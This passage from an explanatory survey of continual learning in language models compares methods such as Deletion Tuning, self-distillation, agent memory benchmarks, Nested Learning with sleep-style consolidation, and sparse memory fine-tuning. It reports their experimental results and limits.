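| Replay of expert demonstrations | 80.2 | 0.6 | 49.2 |
| Separate adapter per task | 79.6 | 0.0 | 51.5 |
| Joint training | 85.8 | – | 51.2 |

The model forgot almost nothing under plain training, so EWC had little forgetting to prevent and mainly hindered learning. Separate adapters preserved performance on every task, as their design guarantees, but the robot did not get better at tasks it had not practised. The gap to joint training was never more than about six points. In three of the tests, Hu and colleagues doubled the training on the weakest task, and the gap closed. The results held with other robot models, changed lighting and different task orders. In a chain of 30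 tasks, the model still retained most of what it had learned.

They then removed each of three ingredients in turn: reinforcement learning, the large pretrained model and the adapter.

| | Success before (%) | Success after (%) | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 56.9 | 81.2 | 0.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning | 56.9 | 29.9 | 78.7 |
| Small network instead of large model | 66.8 | 13.1 | 11.4 |
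| All weights trained, no adapter | 56.9 | 7.3 | 40.9 |

Each change severely damaged performance. The small network's forgetting score of 11.4 is low only because it counts losses after a task's turn in the chain. Success on each task had already fallen by an average of 63 points by the time the chain reached it, so there was little left to lose.

Forgetting was still only 0.6 points when the adapter's rank was 512 instead of 32, so low rank alone does not explain the adapter's benefit. Full fine-tuning changed the weights about ten times as much by one measure of overall size, and changed some layers far more than others. Hu and colleagues suspect that these uneven changes overwrote earlier skills.

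This chain of tasks was favourable because the model had already been trained on demonstrations from the same simulated surroundings, and Hu and colleagues chose tasks that it could sometimes do from the start. Many of the tasks differed only in which object to pick up or where it was. The experiment shows that a robot can refine related skills in sequence, but leaves open whether it could learn unrelated ones.

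### Deletion Tuning

A model can also learn by switching off a few of its weights. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, call this Deletion Tuning. They apply it to one matrix in each layer, the gate projection, which controls how strongly signals pass through part of that layer. Every weight in the matrix gets a trainable score G, and during training the weight is multiplied by

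1 / (1 + exp(−αG))

This factor lies between 0 and 1. The constant α rises from 1,000 to 10,000 during training, which pushes the factor toward 0 or 1. For a weight with a score of 0.001, the factor starts at 0.73 and ends at almost exactly 1. For a score of −0.001, it starts at 0.27 and ends near 0. In the finished model, weights with positive scores keep their original values and the rest become zero.

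The main reinforcement learning runs deleted fewer than 0.05% of the weights. On school mathematics, this raised the score of a Llama model with 8 billion weights from 60.3% to 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. It worked less well on small models. A Llama model with 1 billion weights reached 54.4%, compared with 60.5% for full fine-tuning. The list of deleted weights for the larger model takes up 8.4 MB, while a fully fine-tuned copy takes up over 30,000 MB. Discarding the list restores the original model exactly, as removing an adapter does.

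Lu and colleagues trained Llama models of three sizes on mathematics and tested their old skills along the way on the six general benchmarks. With Deletion Tuning, the average score stayed within one point of the original throughout. Full fine-tuning ended 1.3 to 3.1 points lower, and LoRA and a method that trains a small random set of weights lost up to 5.4 points. One version of the random method trained about as many weights as Deletion Tuning deleted, so the small number of changes cannot explain the difference.

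The KL divergences partly support RL's Razor. Deletion Tuning forgot very little, and its KL never rose above 0.05, while the other methods reached between 0.4 and 1.5. But among those other methods, KL did not precisely predict the amount of forgetting. Full fine-tuning reached the highest KL, 1.5, yet never lost more than 3.1 points, while the run that lost 5.4 points had a KL of at most 1.3.

These results also make the robot study harder to interpret. Full fine-tuning with reinforcement learning lowered the language models' scores by a few points, whereas it ruined the robot model. One possible reason is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Lu and colleagues used a rate a hundred times smaller for full fine-tuning than for LoRA. Hu and colleagues kept the rate the same when they removed the adapter, so some of the damage may have come from steps that were too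 large.

Deletion Tuning has not yet been tested on a chain of tasks. Lu and colleagues tested retention after a single new task, and they suggest combining the deletions for different tasks as future work. However, two sets of deletions that are harmless separately could still do damage when combined.

### New facts and distant tasks

Most of these successes involve skills that the model already had to some degree. Reinforcement learning depends on this, because it can only reward answers that the model produces. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, and GRPO has nothing to learn from. This will usually happen when a model is asked about events that happened after its training ended. Thinking Machines conclude that reinforcement learning cannot teach new knowledge well, so it cannot be enough for continual learning.

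Self-distillation gets around this by showing the teacher the facts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used it to teach Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters of 2025. The model then answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers and 9% after training on the articles alone. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98%, 80% and 7%. However, they tested old skills after training on chemistry, tool use and medicine, but not after training on new facts.

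Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, tested old skills after training models on new facts from news-style passages and medical documents. In one case, ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores by nearly 15 points in instruction following and more than 25 in mathematics. Having the model rephrase the documents first, to make the training more on-policy, did not reduce the damage, and neither did penalizing KL divergence from the original model. LoRA often reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less.

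Skills that had improved most between pretraining and the finished model, such as following instructions, mathematics and programming, declined the most after fine-tuning. Skills already present after pretraining hardly changed. The correlation between the earlier gain and the later loss was about 0.9, which suggests that fine-tuning was moving the model back towards its pretrained state.

Their own method, DiSC, limited both losses to under 5 points while teaching the model more. It splits each document at several points. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, is given everything before a particular sentence, while the student is given only the sentence. Training moves the student's probabilities for each word of that sentence towards the teacher's, so the student has to learn the content of the earlier text. DiSC trains on fixed text rather than the student's own answers, so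 on-policy training is not the only way to limit forgetting. Like SDFT, it uses the model itself, given more information, to produce the training target.

Some forms of reinforcement learning can also cause severe forgetting. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes an off-policy method that requires a language model to follow written instructions for judging and improving its own actions. The model became worse at following these instructions during training, and its score eventually collapsed to zero in every run. The researchers stopped training before the collapse and considered adding a penalty based on Learning without Forgetting. RL's Razor leaves open whether its findings extend to off-policy reinforcement learning.

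Even methods that stay on-policy have trouble with distant tasks. If a task calls for very different behaviour, the nearest solution may still be far from the original model. For example, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues found it difficult to use SDFT to turn a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning first.

Long chains add another difficulty because each step starts from the previous step's model. The proof in RL's Razor concerns the distance from that starting point, not from the first model in the chain. A hundred small moves might largely cancel out if they went in different directions, but would add up to a large one if they all went in the same direction.

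## Keeping new learning in context and external memory

Small changes to the weights can add up over a long chain, and the surest way to prevent this is to leave the weights unchanged. A deployed language model can still learn in context. If a request includes a company's rules for formatting invoices, the model can follow them immediately. Software around the model can save the rules and add them to the input in later conversations. Hou and colleagues therefore include both the time after deployment and gradient-free updates in continual learning.

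*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for such systems, describes both kinds of learning with one formula. If θ stands for the weights, s for everything the system stores outside them, and e for its latest experience, a learning step is

(θ_new, s_new) = U(θ, s, e)

where U is the procedure that makes the update. Fine-tuning changes θ. A system with a frozen model changes only s, so nothing it learns can overwrite the model's earlier abilities, and deleting s restores the original model exactly.

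A removable adapter has the same guarantee and the same weakness. People use the model together with its notes, and a misleading note can make this combined system fail at a task the model could do alone. Frozen weights therefore don't ensure that the system stays valid on earlier tasks.

Work in 2020 showed that large language models could learn many tasks from a few examples in their input. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, and from 2023 researchers built agents that carried lessons from one attempt to the next. An early one, *CLIN* (2023) from the Allen Institute for AI, attempted tasks such as growing a plant in a simulated world called ScienceWorld. When it repeated a task, it beat Reflexion, an earlier agent that also learned from its attempts, by 23 points. Its memory also raised its score on the first try at a new task by 13 points,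 and further updates to the memory added another 7.

### Ways to store experience

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compared the main ways of giving an agent a memory:

- Full context: the software adds every question, action and result to one growing input, which the model rereads as it works.
- Notepad: the model keeps structured notes, updates them at each turn and receives them at the start of the next step.
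- Retrieval: a system called Mem0 extracts short memories from each step, then searches its store for the ten most relevant to the next one.
- Playbook: a system called ACE keeps a collection of lessons and revises it after each problem.
- Compaction: the coding agents Claude Code and Codex hold one long conversation and automatically condense it as it grows.

Keeping the full context discards nothing, but the model has more to read before each new problem. If each of 40 problems adds 2,000 words, the model has 78,000 words of history to read before the last one. Even if it reads the history only once per problem, it reads 1.56 million words in total. With 80 problems, the total would be 6.32 million, about four times as much. The other methods shorten the history, which requires choosing what to leave out before knowing what later problems will need.

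### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues wrote six tasks, each a sequence of problems that share something the agent has to discover. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task.

| Task | Problems | What the agent can discover | What changes along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | The full set of channels, including silent ones | More channels come into use |
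| Fixing bugs in software | 19 | Where the main code and tests are | A second project replaces the first |
| Forecasting survival from a fictional disease | 20 | Which factors affect survival | Five studies use different variables and biased samples |
| Querying a database | 40 | What its obscure table and column names mean | A migration alters the database halfway through |
| Playing poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed strategy | The opponent changes four times, twice back to an earlier type |
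| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth rates and effects of price | The visible store and irrelevant data columns change |

The useful knowledge here is specific to the task, so the model cannot have learned it in pretraining. Chaining questions from existing benchmarks would not have worked, because a strong model could answer each one without learning from the others.

In the database task, the agent answers questions about Amazon products and may run up to 15 exploratory queries for each. A correct answer scores 1 minus the fraction of the query budget used, and a wrong answer scores 0. The agent has to discover, for example, that the tables for electronics begin with "g2" and list prices in cents, while those for the other two product groups use dollars. An agent that remembers this might need only one query and score 0.93, compared with 0.80 if it has to rediscover it with three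 queries.

After question 20, a new column with updated prices appears in the electronics table, and the old column stays. A query that was right before the change still runs without an error but returns an outdated price. The agent has to notice that something it learned correctly is no longer true. In the radio, disease and sales tasks, by contrast, the underlying facts never change, and the agent only sees different parts of them.

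### Measuring gain

A strong model can score well on all this without learning anything along the way. Asawa and colleagues therefore run every system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on each problem. The gain on problem t is

g(t) = r_with(t) − r_without(t)

where r is the reward. Since the tasks use different scales, they also calculate a normalized gain from the average rewards:

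normalized gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

The denominator is the most the system could have improved. In the database task, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 22.05 out of 40 with experience and 8.20 without it. The averages are 0.551 and 0.205, so the normalized gain is 0.346 / 0.795, or 43.6%. Normalized reward uses a similar formula but compares every system with the same baseline, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with no memory.

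Gain is a kind of forward transfer. It is weak evidence of whether the system stays valid on what it learned first, because the agent rarely returns to earlier tasks. Poker comes closest to testing this, when an earlier type of opponent returns.

Results for seven of the twelve systems were as follows. The last column comes from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, where the figures differ somewhat from the paper's:

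| | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost of a full run | Gain on leaderboard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context, Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 22.3 | $30 | 24.1 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 19.0 | $39 | 24.1 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 15.1 | $18 | 22.4 |
| Full context, GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | $18 | 18.9 |
| Full context, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5 | 10.2 | $50 | 19.5 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 3.5 | $32 | 18.2 |
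| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 | $63 | 7.7 |

Keeping the full context, the simplest method, ranked first but captured only a quarter of the possible improvement. ACE cost twice as much and gained a third as much. The results suggest that none of the dedicated memory systems clearly improved on full context. Asawa and colleagues' conclusion that full context outperforms them is a little too strong, because with GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained as much as full context in the paper and slightly more on the leaderboard, and the margins of error are several points wide.

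The leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems in late November 2026, so it had no scores for newer models, which may well do better. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, the later Claude Opus 5 had its widest lead over other models on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. Applying the formula to each task's totals in the paper gives these normalized gains, in per cent:

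| | Full context, Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | Full context, GPT-5.4 | Mem0, GPT-5.4 | ACE, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 24 | 23 | 38 | 20 | 0 |
| Bugs | 23 | 8 | 7 | 27 | 18 |
| Disease | 7 | 16 | −2 | −3 | 13 |
| Database | 25 | 11 | 24 | 36 | 7 |
| Poker | 3 | −25 | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Sales | 71 | 75 | 57 | 42 | 13 |

Sales forecasting accounts for nearly half of the winner's overall gain, while most of the notepad's deficit comes from poker. In that game, Sonnet won 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) when it started every hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept notes.

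A system can also have a high gain because it started badly, so gain and reward have to be read together. On the disease task, Sonnet with a notepad had the lowest reward of all twelve systems but the largest gain, because it had done so poorly without experience.

Asawa and colleagues also split each gain into stability, the part earned on the first problem after a change, and plasticity, the part earned on the problems that follow. Sonnet with a notepad had the most stability, while full context with Sonnet and Claude Code had the most plasticity. ACE and full context with GPT-5.4 showed almost no stability, so they learned mainly from repeated exposure to the same conditions. However, the measure weights each part by its number of problems. Only 3 of the 90 radio scans and 5 of the 120 poker hands come first in their stage, so stability could not have contributed much to the total on those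 tasks.

### AgentCL and Continual Learning Exam

A memory can help only if what it stores is useful in later tasks. *AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing "compositional" task streams, designed so that partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier tasks are useful in later ones, with "naive" streams, which don't guarantee this. The paper also introduces MemProbe, a memory system that stores past interactions, insights and skills and filters out unreliable experiences.

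Across coding, research and language tasks, the compositional streams separated good memory designs from bad ones more clearly than the naive streams, where the difference was slight. On naive streams and held-out tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. A memory system that shows no gain on an arbitrary series of tasks may therefore have had nothing to reuse. By the same reasoning, the gains in Continual Learning Bench, where every task has a shared structure, are probably larger than an agent would get from a mixture of unrelated jobs.

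*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer assignments from 89 professional roles. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, an engineer's team uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts the fixes to the old design, checks them for security and writes a notice for customers. Each level after the first uses the agent's earlier results.

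A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist, which has 27 items on average. The weights stay frozen, but the agent keeps its memory and saved skills through all 120 tasks. In one trial it may submit once per level. In another, it learns after a failed submission which broad category of requirement it missed, and may try again. These are the results for five of the 17 combinations of model and agent software, in per cent:

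| | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, two submissions | Tasks completed, two submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Hermes-Agent | 25.3 | 33.7 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Hermes-Agent | 21.8 | 27.3 | 13.3 |

The second submission raised the median system's score by 5.3 points, but this gain combines the effect of feedback with the effect of another try. The scores also don't show how much the agents' memories helped, because no system ran with its memory reset before each task. *Continual Learning Exam* says that this comparison would be needed.

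The share of completed tasks is low largely because one failed level counts as a failure on all the levels after it, so a low share does not necessarily mean the model failed to learn. With two submissions, Opus 5 passed 86% of first levels. Of the later levels it reached, it passed 66% of second levels, 69% of third, 85% of fourth and 70% of fifth. These rates neither rise nor fall steadily, and they are hard to interpret because later levels have longer checklists but the agent reaches them only in tasks that have suited it so far.

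The software around the model greatly affects how many levels it passes. With the same six models and two submissions, Hermes-Agent passed an average of 28.2% of levels and OpenClaw 16.8%. The two differ in more than how they store experience, so memory may explain only part of the gap.

### When notes do harm

Asawa and colleagues often saw agents form a wrong belief early and keep it despite feedback that their answers were wrong. A full history keeps the original mistake in the input along with the correction, while an agent that writes a summary may record the mistake as a fact and drop the evidence against it.

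Agents also made the opposite error. In the sales task, one decided that it had overestimated demand for king-size bed frames in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year through 2039. A year later it decided that it had underestimated demand, and forecast a rise from 321 to 580 by 2040. The true growth rate was constant, and the agent had years of data from which to estimate it, but it gave more weight to its latest score. The stability-plasticity dilemma therefore also arises when an agent stores what it learns in text instead of weights.

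An agent can have the right notes and still not use them. In the disease task, one agent had already seen studies that measured family history and cognitive scores. When a later study left out these measures, the agent decided that patient groups defined by them did not apply, and submitted the same survival estimates for 28 of the 36 groups.

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that notes can damage an earlier ability. They chose 19 ARC-AGI visual reasoning puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. They then gave it the puzzles one at a time with the correct solutions, and had it rewrite its list of lessons after each. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 solved only about half of the puzzles when it used the list, although its weights had not changed.

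They repeated the experiment ten times on a wider set of 33 puzzles. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of lessons and 38.5% after ten. When GPT-5.4 instead summarised all 19 original puzzles in a single update, it still solved them all after 50 rounds of refreshing the summary. So accuracy fell because the memory was repeatedly rewritten piecemeal, not because of the examples.

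Zhang and colleagues found three causes. The model grouped problems that only looked alike. It dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, so the lesson interfered with neighbouring tasks. When many similar problems came in a row, its lessons fitted those problems too closely.

More capable models did not escape the pattern. In a related experiment, a coding agent had full control over its memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything in it. Accuracy in per cent was:

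| | No memory | Best point | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Sonnet 5 kept part of its gain, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up worse than if they had never taken notes.

Keeping the original records helped. When Zhang and colleagues let agents choose whether to keep, delete or summarise records, the agents mostly kept them and were twice as accurate as agents that had to summarise every time. This fits the good results of full context in Continual Learning Bench. But Zhang and colleagues don't consider keeping the records a lasting solution, because they grow without limit. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, adds that unchecked growth harms performance because errors spread through the store.

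Context windows, the limits on how much a model can read at once, have grown, but long tasks still fill them. In one of its game benchmarks, Epoch AI lets a model play eight times to learn before two scored attempts, and for most models it condenses the history at around 250,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The sequences in Continual Learning Bench contain at most 120 problems. An assistant that works for a company for years would have to summarise much more of its history, and repeated summarising caused the damage in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

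### Whether notes can hold a skill

A fact such as "electronics prices are in cents" fits easily into a note, but a skill may not, because a model could have full written instructions and still be unable to carry them out. Critics of relying on notes compare a model that does so to a person with amnesia, who can look everything up but never gets better with practice.

The evidence is mixed. *CLIN* did better on tasks it had never tried, so its notes contained more than the answers to old ones. *ContinualSkillBench* tests agents that build a library of skills over 100 linked subtasks in each of five domains. Working through the subtasks in order generally improved performance, but the size of the improvement varied widely by model and domain.

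Some skills can also be saved as programs. In the sales task, the agent could save its code and fitted forecasting models and run them again the next year. This may partly explain why gains were so large there. A saved program does the same thing every time, and the agent doesn't have to work out the procedure again from a description.

In poker, however, Sonnet played much worse with its notepad than without, even though one opponent's strategy, calling every bet and never bluffing, fits on a single line. So Sonnet either wrote down the wrong things or could not turn its notes into good bets. A model can use notes to decide which of its abilities to use and in what order, but its frozen weights still have to carry out each step. If they can't, a longer note is unlikely to help.

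Training on the same experience might work better in such cases, but Asawa and colleagues tested no method that changes the weights. Their results show how well current agents perform with notes, but not whether training would make them better at poker.

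## Moving new learning from fast to slow weights

Training an agent on its experience, instead of giving it notes, brings back the stability-plasticity dilemma in the weights. One proposal is to put new learning into weights that change quickly. A separate process, called consolidation, gradually moves it into weights that change slowly.

The idea comes from research on the brain. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly published the theory of complementary learning systems, which drew on the failures of neural networks that learn one thing after another. In this theory, the hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, quickly records particular experiences. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns general knowledge from many of them. The hippocampus replays recent memories so that the neocortex can learn them a little at a time, mixed with older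 ones. If the neocortex learned each new experience in one go, it would overwrite what it already held. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) says that this transfer happens largely during deep sleep, and that it extracts general patterns instead of copying the raw experience.

### Nested Learning and Hope

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) treat a model as a set of parts that each learn at their own speed. A part's speed is its update frequency, the number of times its weights change per unit of time. By this measure, a standard language model has only two speeds. Its attention layers, which combine information from across the input, respond to every new word but keep nothing once the input ends. Its feedforward blocks, which store much of the knowledge from pretraining, never change after training.

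The paper's own design, Hope, fills in the speeds between these extremes. It replaces a feedforward block with a series of blocks, and the output of each block is the input of the next. Each block has its own interval, C. It keeps its weights fixed for C steps while the gradients add up, and then makes a single update:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ( g(1) + g(2) + … + g(C) )

Here θ stands for the block's weights, g(t) is the gradient at step t, and η is the learning rate, which can differ between blocks. Hope also has a layer that adjusts its own weights as it processes the input. Developers can start the blocks from an existing model's weights instead of training Hope from scratch.

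Suppose three blocks update every 1, 10 and 100 steps, respectively. Over 100 steps they make 100, 10 and 1 updates, or 111 in total, compared with 300 if every block updated at every step. The computer still has to calculate gradients for every step, but it can calculate a block's gradients between updates in parallel because the block's weights don't change during that time.

A simplified version, in which each block is a single weight, shows what happens to an old task. All three weights start at 1, the right value for the old task, and a new task pulls them towards 0. The gradient at each step equals the weight's current value, and the learning rate is 0.005. The first weight therefore shrinks by 0.5% at every step, the second by 5% every 10 steps, and the third by 50% every 100 steps:

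| Steps on the new task | Updates every step | Updates every 10 steps | Updates every 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 99 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

For 99 steps, the slowest weight still holds the old task perfectly. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues have this kind of protection in mind, where one block may still hold knowledge that another has lost. In some versions of the design, the faster blocks also start from values learned at the slower levels, so they can recover lost knowledge.

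At step 100, however, the slowest weight makes all its postponed changes at once, and by step 1,000 none of the three weights retains anything of the old task. A smaller learning rate for the slowest weight would only delay this loss. At a rate of 0.0005, the weight would still be at 0.60 after 1,000 steps but would fall to 0.01 after 10,000, and it would also learn the new task ten times more slowly. Real blocks have many weights and affect one another, so they would not decay in such a regular pattern.

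Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Hope, accept that moving new learning to slower weights only postpones forgetting. The slower blocks have to store new knowledge in the same weights that hold the old. They add that forgetting can still occur when all the blocks update at the same time, as they do at step 100 in the example.

### The sleep method

Their remedy is to add a "sleep" stage, in which the model takes in little or no new input and trains on text it generates itself. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, a post from October 2026, presents this as a way for language models to keep adding new facts after deployment. The method takes its terms from human sleep, but it uses forms of training described in earlier sections. Sleep has two phases, consolidation and "dreaming".

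Consolidation happens whenever a block is due for an update, so that the model can save what the block holds before overwriting it:

1. The system calculates the block's update but does not apply it yet.
2. It unlocks a few new weights in the next slower block. These form two thin matrices, as in LoRA, and a router decides which inputs use them.
3. It sets up two versions of the model. The teacher is the model as it was before the update. The student has the updated block and the new weights.
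4. It trains only the new weights, until the student behaves like the teacher.
5. It applies the update and clears any weights that earlier sleeps had added to the faster block, which makes room for later learning.

In the example with intervals of 1, 10 and 100, the middle block transfers its knowledge ten times for each update of the slowest block, so the slowest block receives ten sets of new weights in that time. Distillation usually trains a small model to imitate a large one, but here the student is larger because it has the extra weights.

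The system has no outside data during sleep, so the teacher writes the training texts. The student learns to match the teacher's word probabilities, both on these texts and on texts of its own, which is a form of on-policy distillation. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues found that a student trained only in this way had access to the knowledge but used it poorly. They therefore added reinforcement learning, in which the student sees the start of one of the teacher's texts and has to continue it. The reward is

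r = γ · r_meaning + (1 − γ) · r_wording

where γ sets the balance between the two parts. The first part, r_meaning, is 1 if a separate model judges that the two continuations mean the same, and 0 otherwise. The second, r_wording, is 1 minus the number of edits needed to turn one continuation into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. If both are 20 words long, mean the same and differ by 5 edits, r_wording is 0.75. With γ at 0.5, the total reward is 0.875. If the number of edits is above a set limit, r_wording is 0.

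Dreaming builds on SEAL, a method from *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) in which a model writes its own training data and instructions for updating its weights. Given a passage with new facts, the sleeping model writes several "dreams", or synthetic training texts about the passage. While it writes, the router switches on a randomly chosen set of weights to mix in unrelated knowledge. The system keeps the dreams that would change the model most, judged by their gradients, plus a few random ones. It then fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each dream. If the copy does better on a test, the dream gets a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. The system then trains the model to write more dreams like the rewarded ones.

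In *Language Models Need Sleep*, the reward for dreaming depends on a test with known answers, such as questions about the passage. Someone or something has to supply those answers, although the abstract describes dreaming as working "without human supervision".

### What the sleep experiments measured

Two experiments tested whether the model stayed valid on earlier tasks, and both used consolidation without dreaming. In one, Llama-based models with 3 and 8 billion weights learned to classify texts in a class-incremental setting. The three datasets covered 150 kinds of request to a digital assistant, 77 kinds of question to a bank and 70 categories of encyclopedia entry. Hope with consolidation was the most accurate on all three, ahead of EWC, plain in-context learning, a method that adds an external classifier, and Hope without the sleep stage.

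In the other experiment, models learned to translate Manchu, Kalamang, or both in sequence. Neither language was in their pretraining. Plain in-context learning did much worse when learning both, and largely fell back to what the model could do before. Hope retained more with each added consolidation stage, and with three stages it came close to its scores from learning each language alone. Supervised fine-tuning forgot so much that it did worse than plain in-context learning on at least one of the languages. The result favours consolidation, but the experiment tested a sequence of only two languages.

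The tests of the full method, with dreaming, asked a different question. The model read passages from SQuAD, a collection of Wikipedia extracts with questions, and then had to answer the questions without seeing the passages. It learned either a single passage or 200 together, with 974 questions in the larger test. The figures are the percentage answered correctly:

| | One passage | 200 passages |
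|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuned on the passages | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, two memory speeds | 48.1 | 44.3 |
| Sleep, four memory speeds | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep, without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Most of the gain came from dreaming, which raised the score on one passage from 2.3 to 15.5 points above ordinary fine-tuning. SEAL gets most of the same benefit because it also trains on text the model writes about the passage. The extra memory speeds raised the scores by 0.8 and 1.9 points. So for learning facts, rewriting the material seems to matter much more than moving it between fast and slow weights.

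Using a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the full method also succeeded in 80% of attempts at abstract visual puzzles from the ARC collection, compared with 72.5% for SEAL and none for in-context learning. However, the test had only eight puzzles, with five attempts at each, so the full method succeeded 32 times out of 40 and SEAL 29 times. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues had also filtered out puzzles that the standard methods could not solve.

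Neither the SQuAD test nor the puzzles measured whether the model kept its older skills. The evidence on retention therefore comes only from consolidation, and the evidence on dreaming covers only new learning. Running both phases over many sleeps, and testing the model on the old tasks after each sleep, would show whether the two phases work together.

### Growth, cost and errors

Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues attribute catastrophic forgetting to a lack of capacity, so their model unlocks new weights at every sleep. This explanation is doubtful for short chains, since McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot its first list even though it had room for both. New weights probably help for the same reason they do in the freezing methods. But in a long chain, capacity does eventually run out, as it did with PackNet.

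The only direct test of the extra weights was on competition mathematics. With Qwen3-8B, removing them lowered the scores on three tests from 79.2%, 69.0% and 46.1% to 78.2%, 67.9% and 44.9%. This loss of about one point is small, but the experiment covered only one round of training on one subject. Extra capacity would matter more after many rounds on different subjects.

A model that slept often could grow substantially. In a model with 8 billion weights in 32 layers, each 4,096 units wide, a new pair of rank-64 matrices in each layer has 2 × 4,096 × 64 = 524,288 weights, or about 17 million across all the layers. One sleep a night would add about 6 billion weights in a year. Clearing the faster blocks saves space in them, but the slowest block can't be cleared this way because it has no slower block to pass its knowledge to. In practice, developers would include all the extra weights from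 the start and keep them switched off until needed, so the model would have a fixed limit. The router also has to choose among more and more sets of weights, and this choice was the weak point of the adapter methods.

Consolidation also takes computing time. For the same number of training steps, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues found supervised fine-tuning four times as efficient. But they note that fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores, so their method took less computing time for a given result. That comparison does not establish the total computing time over a model's lifetime, because a model has to consolidate again each time a block is due for an update, whether or not it has learned anything useful. Dreaming adds more computing time, because the system has to fine-tune a separate copy of the model to judge each dream. For each ARC puzzle,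 the model wrote 60 dreams and kept 15.

Learning from self-generated text carries a further risk, because the student is trained to match the teacher even where the teacher is wrong. If the fast weights have picked up a false claim from a conversation, successful consolidation makes it permanent in the slow weights. A person can delete a false line from an agent's notes, but finding the same mistake in the weights is much harder. Even when the generated text contains no mistakes, the student can lose skills that the text doesn't cover, as in generative replay.

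Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues cite evidence that self-training can do harm. Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a teacher model with access to extra information, such as a worked solution, can train a student model to stop expressing uncertainty as it reasons. The student improved quickly on familiar problems, but its performance on unfamiliar ones fell by up to 40%. Other studies found that repeated self-distillation can make training collapse. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues argue that their method is safer because it stores new knowledge in separate weights before dreaming changes the model. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because they report no scores on older skills in the dreaming experiments.

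### Sparse memory fine-tuning

A model can also write new facts straight into its lasting weights if it changes very few of them. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, did this with a 1.3-billion-weight language model. They replaced one feedforward block in the middle of the model with a memory layer of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For every word, the layer compares the input with the keys, picks the 32 closest matches and blends their values. Even though it does this four times in parallel, each word uses only a tiny part of the memory.

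Training every slot that a new text uses still caused forgetting, because some slots do general work, such as handling grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore look for slots that the new text uses often and ordinary text uses rarely. They score them with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words that best characterise a document:

score = (the slot's share of all lookups in the new text) × log( (N + 1) / (n + 1) )

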